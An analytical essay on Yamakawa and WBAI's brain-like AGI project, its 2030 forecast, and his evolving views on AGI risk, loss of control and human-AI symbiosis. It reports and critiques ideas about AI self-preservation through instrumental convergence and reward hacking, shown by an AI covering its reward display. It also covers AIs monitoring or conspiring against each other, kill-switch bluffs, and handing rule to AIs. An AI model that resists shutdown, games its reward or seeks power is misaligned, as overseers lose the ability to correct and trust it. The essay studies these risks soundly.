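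Ichisugi has continued to work on a brain-like alternative. *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計* ("Design of a brain-like AGI that learns its own control programs"), by Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues, describes a design centred on a set of action rules, which play the role of the brain's prefrontal cortex. The rules change the state of the other components, including memories for facts and past events, and control the flow of information between them. The system is meant to learn its rules through unsupervised and reinforcement learning. The team had confirmed that the individual techniques worked and believed it could integrate them, but it too had yet to build the complete system.

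This reading requires a looser standard for "brain-inspired" than WBAI's. WBAI defined its approach as learning from the architecture of the entire brain, and no one designed a counterpart to the hippocampus or basal ganglia into the transformer. Artificial neural networks do borrow loosely from neurons, and Yamakawa's 2021 paper describes DeepMind, Hassabis's company, as referring to the brain at a fairly high level of abstraction. If that were enough, most modern AI would qualify.

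### A human-level AGI by any route

On the third reading, 2030 is a forecast of when AGI will be built, by anyone and by any method. That forecast has held up well, and AGI may arrive before 2030.

In September 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Both men profit from the technology, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

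WBAI did have a definition, and one result that the AGI Society cites bears directly on it. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI for general intelligence, tried Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions in words. The system has to explore, infer the goal, model how the environment works and plan its actions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

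The lower score is fairer for comparing companies' models under identical conditions. The higher score matters more for WBAI's purposes, because the definition is about whether a system can solve unforeseen problems, and a system may reasonably keep its own notes while doing so. OpenAI's developers could foresee that someone would test their model on puzzles of this general kind, but they did not have to supply the rules or goal of each environment. Working those out is much of what Yamakawa meant by handling problems that the designers had not anticipated.

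The other half of the definition is the ability to solve many kinds of problems. By late 2026 people used the leading language models for work as different as programming and translation, so it is hard to dispute that the models met this requirement. Yamakawa's 2016 article did not require an AGI to be conscious or to learn from a blank slate, so some common objections to calling such a model an AGI fail by WBAI's standards. By WBAI's original definition, it is reasonable to say that AGI had arrived by December 2026.

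Yamakawa himself came to consider that definition too weak. In *人間レベルAIへの到達を定義するための包括的技術地図* ("A comprehensive technology map for defining the arrival of human-level AI"), Yamakawa and Matsuo (2023) argued that solving various tasks with one system can't be a sufficient condition for AGI, because nobody can fully list the tasks a general system should perform. They proposed a map of the operations a mind performs on its model of the world, and matched it to McKinsey's list of abilities used in paid work. A developer who implemented every operation on the map should in principle be able to build a human-level AI.

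Even a score of 99.9 per cent on one benchmark is limited evidence of human-level AI by that standard, because a system could do very well in unfamiliar environments and still lack an operation that some jobs require. Someone would have to check the models of 2026 against the map item by item. Under the stricter standard, there is therefore reason to doubt that human-level AI existed in December 2026, but much less reason to doubt that it could exist by 2030.

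In 2015 WBAI's date of 2030 looked bold because it was ten years earlier than the expert median Goertzel had cited. If Brockman is right, the date was about four years too late. That would be fairly close for an average of a few enthusiasts' guesses, but it doesn't support the reasoning behind the project, because the systems that led to the earlier date take little from the architecture of the brain.

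Yamakawa seems to have prepared for this outcome. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity") (2024), he expected AGI to appear in various forms in the near future and gave the brain-like kind the job of helping people and far more intelligent machines trust each other. In his invitation to the first workshop that year, he also promoted brain-like systems as easier to interpret and more compatible with people. In March 2026 he and Tawatsuji published "The Enduring Value of Human Brain-morphic AGI in the Era of Universal Intelligence" in *Artificial Intelligence*, the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. A brain-like AGI could do the job he described in 2024 even if it arrived after 2030 and after other AGIs, provided people were still able to use it.

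## Yamakawa on the risks of AGI and life with superintelligence

Yamakawa was already warning about the dangers of AGI in 2017, while WBAI was promoting its development. At the time, he expected people to keep some control over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence. By 2023 he doubted they could, and much of his later work is about living with an AI that nobody controls.

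### Destructive power and open development

In the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an edited version of the April 2017 interview, Yamakawa discussed existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. He said that people fighting with bamboo spears in a large field are very unlikely to wipe each other out, but in a small room full of bombs, any one of them could kill everybody. Ten people in that room might manage to watch and trust one another, but he could not imagine ten billion doing so. He expected defences to improve too, but engineers tend to develop them in response to new weapons. He therefore thought there would inevitably be periods when people could destroy humanity and had no adequate defence.

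AGI could bring such periods closer. Yamakawa pointed out that a human-level AGI could work as an AI researcher and immediately start producing many more researchers like itself, all working around the clock. He considered faster science the greatest benefit of AGI because it might help solve environmental and food problems. But faster science also means faster weapons development. He also worried that AI would enrich some people and not others, and that the resulting resentment could lead to war.

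Yamakawa hoped for a society of augmented humans and publicly shared AIs. This society would be too complex for anyone to understand fully, but humans would still control the "basic directions". He also thought that building AI like a brain would make it easier to give it human behaviour and values, and that people would therefore find it comparatively easy to communicate with, even in a world that also contained superintelligence.

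In 2018 Yamakawa and colleagues argued that open, nonprofit development would guard against a monopoly on AGI. A monopolist could keep the benefits for itself and would have no rival strong enough to restrain it. But if an AGI can help someone design a weapon, publishing instructions for building AGI gives more people that help. Open development makes sense if defenders can use AGI at least as well as attackers can, but in 2017 Yamakawa expected attackers to be ahead some of the time.

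### Why people might lose control

The later argument begins with self-preservation. An AI with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and prevent interference, because these help it reach that goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. At an August 2025 panel organised by SIG-AGI, the AGI study group of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, Yamakawa illustrated it with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Even a robot that only fetches coffee needs to preserve itself, since it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off.

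In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo (2023) argued that even if developers gave an advanced AI the goal of serving people, it would probably give increasing priority to its own survival, because a sufficiently intelligent system tends to interfere with goals that others set for it. In their example, an AI reads a number on a display through a camera and receives a reward based on that number. It then covers the display with a piece of paper showing a better number. They acknowledged that someone might still find a way to control such systems, but said that a decade of discussion had produced no effective solution and that there might be little time left.

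Instrumental convergence is a good reason to expect an AI to preserve itself, but not to expect self-preservation to replace its original goal. The robot would preserve itself so that it could deliver the coffee, and an AI whose goal really was human welfare would preserve itself to serve that goal. The display example shows instead that an AI can satisfy the measure of a goal without achieving what its designers meant. This is the problem of alignment, or making AI pursue what people intend. Yamakawa and Matsuo's conclusion that people should prepare for a loss of control is still sensible, because preparing only requires thinking it might happen.

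### Handing power to digital life

To prepare for superintelligence, Yamakawa and Matsuo proposed that humans voluntarily hand over their position as Earth's rulers to a society of digital life forms, a transfer they called the "life revolution".

They traced human conflict to the way life reproduces. Organisms make near-copies of themselves, which compete for limited resources. This competition has favoured aggression, a preference for others of the same kind, and suspicion of anyone whose intentions are hard to read. These traits become an existential risk once those who have them gain nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

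Digital life forms could avoid some of these problems. They could save their state, shut down and restart, so they would have less reason to cling to life. They could share designs and communicate reliably. Each would break a common goal into smaller goals of its own and check that the others were doing the same. If each were confident that the others' goals were acceptable, none would need to attack first.

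This argument compares actual human society with a digital society as its designers would like it to be. Software can copy itself far faster than any animal can breed, so digital life could compete for resources even more fiercely. Preventing this depends on the system that keeps the digital society's members' goals in line, and the paper acknowledges that the route to a stable digital society was not fully worked out.

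It is also unclear what would happen to people. The preprint takes the "survival of information" as life's universal goal, partly because no promising alternative had been found. But a digital society could meet that goal by preserving a complete archive of human culture after the last human had died, an outcome most people would call a catastrophe.

Yamakawa and Matsuo wanted a soft landing. They expected AIs to need human minds at first, then human bodies for some physical tasks, and eventually neither. From then on, only humans would benefit from the relationship, and there would be "no guarantee" that the AIs would keep any friendly values they started with. People would have to rely on "digital sapiences", human-like agents that could represent them in a society that moved too fast for humans to follow. Yamakawa and Matsuo did not know whether such agents would be ready in time. They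 also recognised that many people would be uncomfortable with an outcome in which only human-like patterns in software survived.

They later withdrew the paper from the journal they had submitted it to. In *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, Yamakawa (2024) reworked the paper's first half with more emphasis on human survival, arguing that a well-designed digital society could be a stable foundation for human society. Yamakawa's argument establishes at most that a digital society could last. Such a society might support people, but it might equally ignore them or take their resources.

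### Post-singularity symbiosis

In June 2024, Yamakawa outlined a research field called post-singularity symbiosis in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*. The field studies how humans could adapt and survive in a world dominated by superintelligence while keeping as many of their present values as possible. It assumes that superintelligence will probably arrive, that it will be hard to stop, and that any superintelligence that lasts will want to maintain its own software and hardware. Yamakawa acknowledged that the research might be unnecessary if superintelligence takes more than a century to arrive, humanity halts its development, or someone learns to control it.

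He divided the field into three areas. In superintelligence analysis, researchers would simulate societies of AI agents to see what values develop and what makes such societies unstable. They would also ask what use a superintelligence might have for people, and when it would stop needing them.

Researchers working on superintelligence guidance would look for ways to encourage altruism towards all intelligent life, manage the period before a superintelligence became stable and keep communication with it open. Yamakawa also suggested considering switches that would trigger electromagnetic pulse attacks, and bluffing that humanity had various kill switches. He said the purpose was to make superintelligence more robust by exposing it to possible attacks, but warned that such measures could destroy trust. The bluff would also be difficult in practice, because it would have to fool something much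 more intelligent than the people bluffing, and Yamakawa published the idea on a public forum.

Human enhancement is mostly about social matters, such as finding purpose without traditional work, passing on culture, decentralising institutions and perhaps settling in space. Yamakawa also drafted ten principles for human survival, including treating AI as a partner and protecting human rights even under AI rule.

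*Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) added the well-being of AI to the field's aims. Okamoto announced the field's first workshop for March 2025, at an AI conference in Pennsylvania.

### Brain-like AI as a bridge

In this plan, WBAI's engineering serves as a means of communication. In his 2024 essay on brain-like AI as a bridge, Yamakawa argued that people should recognise a superintelligence's rights if it acts to preserve itself and reacts to its circumstances with something like pain. He proposed "mutual alignment", in which humans and superintelligence adjust to each other.

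Yamakawa argued that a human-brain-like AGI could help because it would think like a person but at close to the speed of a superintelligence. Researchers could also match its computations to activity in the nervous system to recognise states such as pain or empathy. He called this "brain-based interpretability".

Yamakawa gave such an AGI five possible roles. It could simulate human thinking for a superintelligence that had trouble understanding people, and explain the superintelligence's reasoning to people. It could also carry on human culture, argue for the survival and welfare of living humans, and be humanity's successor. The last two roles conflict, because the AGI would be arguing for the survival of people it may replace.

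Since another project might build the first AGI, Yamakawa wanted to be ready to convert early AGIs into a brain-like form. He planned to publish the necessary design information as soon as possible.

Language models have weakened part of this argument, because they can hold fluent conversations without a brain-like design. Such a design might still help people check what lies behind an AI's words, but only if researchers have correctly identified what each part does. The same cells have different functions in the two cortical datasets of January 2025. Researchers who relied on the wrong interpretation could misread the AI's state without realizing it.

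A brain-like design would not guarantee good values either. Kind people and murderers have the same brain regions with broadly the same connections, and much of the difference between them comes from experience or from details too fine to appear in WBAI's wiring data. A brain-like AGI might also inherit the faults that Yamakawa and Matsuo listed in 2023. Being able to restart might remove its fear of death, but evolution has built fear and aggression into circuits that WBAI plans to copy, including the amygdala. Leaving those circuits out might also remove the capacity for pain and empathy that was supposed to make the AGI a good interpreter.

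Human faults in an AGI would at least be familiar, since people have long experience of recognising ambition and deceit in one another. But nobody has dealt with these faults in a mind that can copy itself and think much faster than people do. A brain-like AGI would therefore need to be aligned before anyone could trust it to help align another system.

### Benevolence, AI police and a treaty

The bridge to superintelligence is useful only if the superintelligence is willing to listen. Yamakawa (2025) addressed this in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* with the benevolent convergence hypothesis, which holds that advanced AI may come to have benevolent values under certain conditions. He adopted it on the grounds that human efforts would be futile without this possibility.

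That is a reason to act as if the hypothesis might be true, but not evidence for it. Suppose a benevolent superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of emerging if people do nothing and a 15 per cent chance if they try to help. The extra five points would be worth a great deal of work. If the chance is zero either way, the work makes no difference, so planners who have already given up on preventing superintelligence can ignore that case. For planners who haven't, the less likely benevolence is, the more important it becomes to delay or stop development.

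In the same paper, Yamakawa called for ethics that AIs develop for themselves, alignment combined with several layers of monitoring, diplomacy to keep human society stable, and an international alliance to liaise with AI. On 13 June 2025, he published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* under his own name. In its single sentence, he describes humanity's most promising route as letting humans, AIs and other intelligences "live in symbiosis and flourish together". The early signatories included the neural network theorist Shunichi Amari and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

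Yamakawa explained how this might work at a Tokyo event the following month. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he proposed an "AI immune system" in which AIs would monitor and restrain rogue AIs. A treaty of mutual benefit would commit humans and AIs to joint defence. Decentralised human groups that AIs trusted would help manage a transition from human-led government to shared and finally AI-led government. In 2017, by contrast, he had wanted humans to keep control of society's basic directions.

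AI police could keep up with other AIs when human supervisors could not, but they would protect people only if the AI society treated harming people as an offence. The panel at the event favoured a world of many AIs with diverse values, comparing it to the eight million gods of Shinto. Two weeks later, at the SIG-AGI panel, Yamakawa said that only about 10 to 100 AIs would probably have final decision-making authority, because having more would increase the risk that one would run out of control or several would conspire. A world could have many AIs and let only a few make final decisions, but then most of its diversity would offer people little protection.

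The stronger side also needs a reason to keep a treaty. *Emergent Machine Ethics* (2025), by Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues, proposes using game theory and simulations to look for such reasons. The goal is to find conditions under which cooperative ethics is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small number of agents who behave differently cannot do better than the rest and spread.

If two AIs each gain 2 points in every round they cooperate, each earns 20 points over ten rounds. An AI that cheats in the first round gains 3 points and then nothing, because the other refuses to deal with it again. But an AI loses nothing by cheating a human who cannot punish it and offers nothing it could not get alone. AIs could thus develop a stable ethics among themselves that left people out. The team acknowledged that a superintelligence's power over humans might rule out true cooperation, and described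 convergence on cooperative ethics as hoped for rather than inevitable.

Yamakawa continued this work on 1 January 2026, when he announced the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026), a group he chairs within the nonprofit AI Alignment Network. The group invited researchers on AI immune systems and machine ethics to collaborate. Later that month, an AI conference in Singapore held a workshop with "emergent machine ethics" in its title, where Inoue (2026) presented work on language models and democratic decisions.

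### Whether coexistence requires alignment first

In a comment on *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a reader raised the main objection, that people could coexist as equals with a superintelligence only if someone first solved the alignment or control problem. Otherwise, the reader argued, the superintelligence would eventually do something people considered catastrophic. Another reader replied that the manifesto implies more work on alignment and control, not less, and is also an attempt to find ways people could do well if control fails. That might matter most with a superintelligence that was neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned.

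The reply fairly describes Yamakawa's plan, which includes alignment and monitoring. But accepting it means accepting much of the objection. A treaty will not restrain a superintelligence that is indifferent to people, and much of the alignment work is already done if it cares about them. Symbiosis research could make the most difference between these two cases, with an AI whose values are still developing or that has its own reason to keep people around.

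Yamakawa has suggested a few such reasons. Asked at the July 2025 event what humans could offer AIs, he pointed to the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have developed over long periods, which AIs could use as a reference. At the August panel he said that an intelligent AI should value diversity because nobody can predict what a society will need to survive, though he was unsure how far the AI would apply this principle to people.

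These ideas are open to an objection in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an article on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence. The article argues that people often think of something an AI might want, notice that humans provide it, and wrongly conclude that the AI will keep humans. An AI that valued biological robustness could study it and copy the useful parts. One that valued diversity could create new kinds of mind, or keep a few people in conditions they would hate. Yamakawa himself expected humans to stop being useful to AI eventually, so his plan depends on a superintelligence coming to value people for their own sake.

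Another doubt is whether people will support the idea. An opinion column carried by NDTV in 2025 saw merit in treating AIs as colleagues but predicted that Yamakawa's comments would probably be ignored. Yamakawa has argued that Asian cultures find it easier to see machines as peers, and the column cites an Ipsos survey in which 25 per cent of Japanese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, compared with 64 per cent of Americans. Such attitudes may affect how willing people are to trust AI, whether or not it is trustworthy.

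### Promoting AGI while warning of extinction

Yamakawa's work contains two answers to the charge that he is helping to create the danger he warns about. The first is that superintelligence is coming anyway, so it is better to have a brain-like AGI that can speak for people than to have only AIs that cannot. The second is that humans are not safe without AI either. At the July 2025 event he argued that friendly AIs could manage nuclear weapons and other catastrophic technologies, giving people a better chance of survival than they would have alone.

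Both answers support promoting safe AGI, but not a fast timetable. If friendly AIs would improve the odds and unfriendly ones would ruin them, it is worth waiting until developers can tell which they are building. At the August panel, Yamakawa seemed to recognise the value of waiting. When Naoto Iwahashi, a more sceptical researcher, doubted that AI would seriously threaten humanity for at least several decades, Yamakawa replied that the remaining technical barriers gave people valuable time to prepare.

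WBAI exists to remove those barriers. With its small budget, it has probably done little to bring AGI closer, so it has probably caused little harm. The conflict would become serious if its method succeeded. Safety researchers would want its design data to interpret a brain-like mind, while developers would want the same data to build one. The brain reference architecture was made for both uses, so WBAI could not publish what safety researchers need without also publishing much of what anyone would need to build the AGI.
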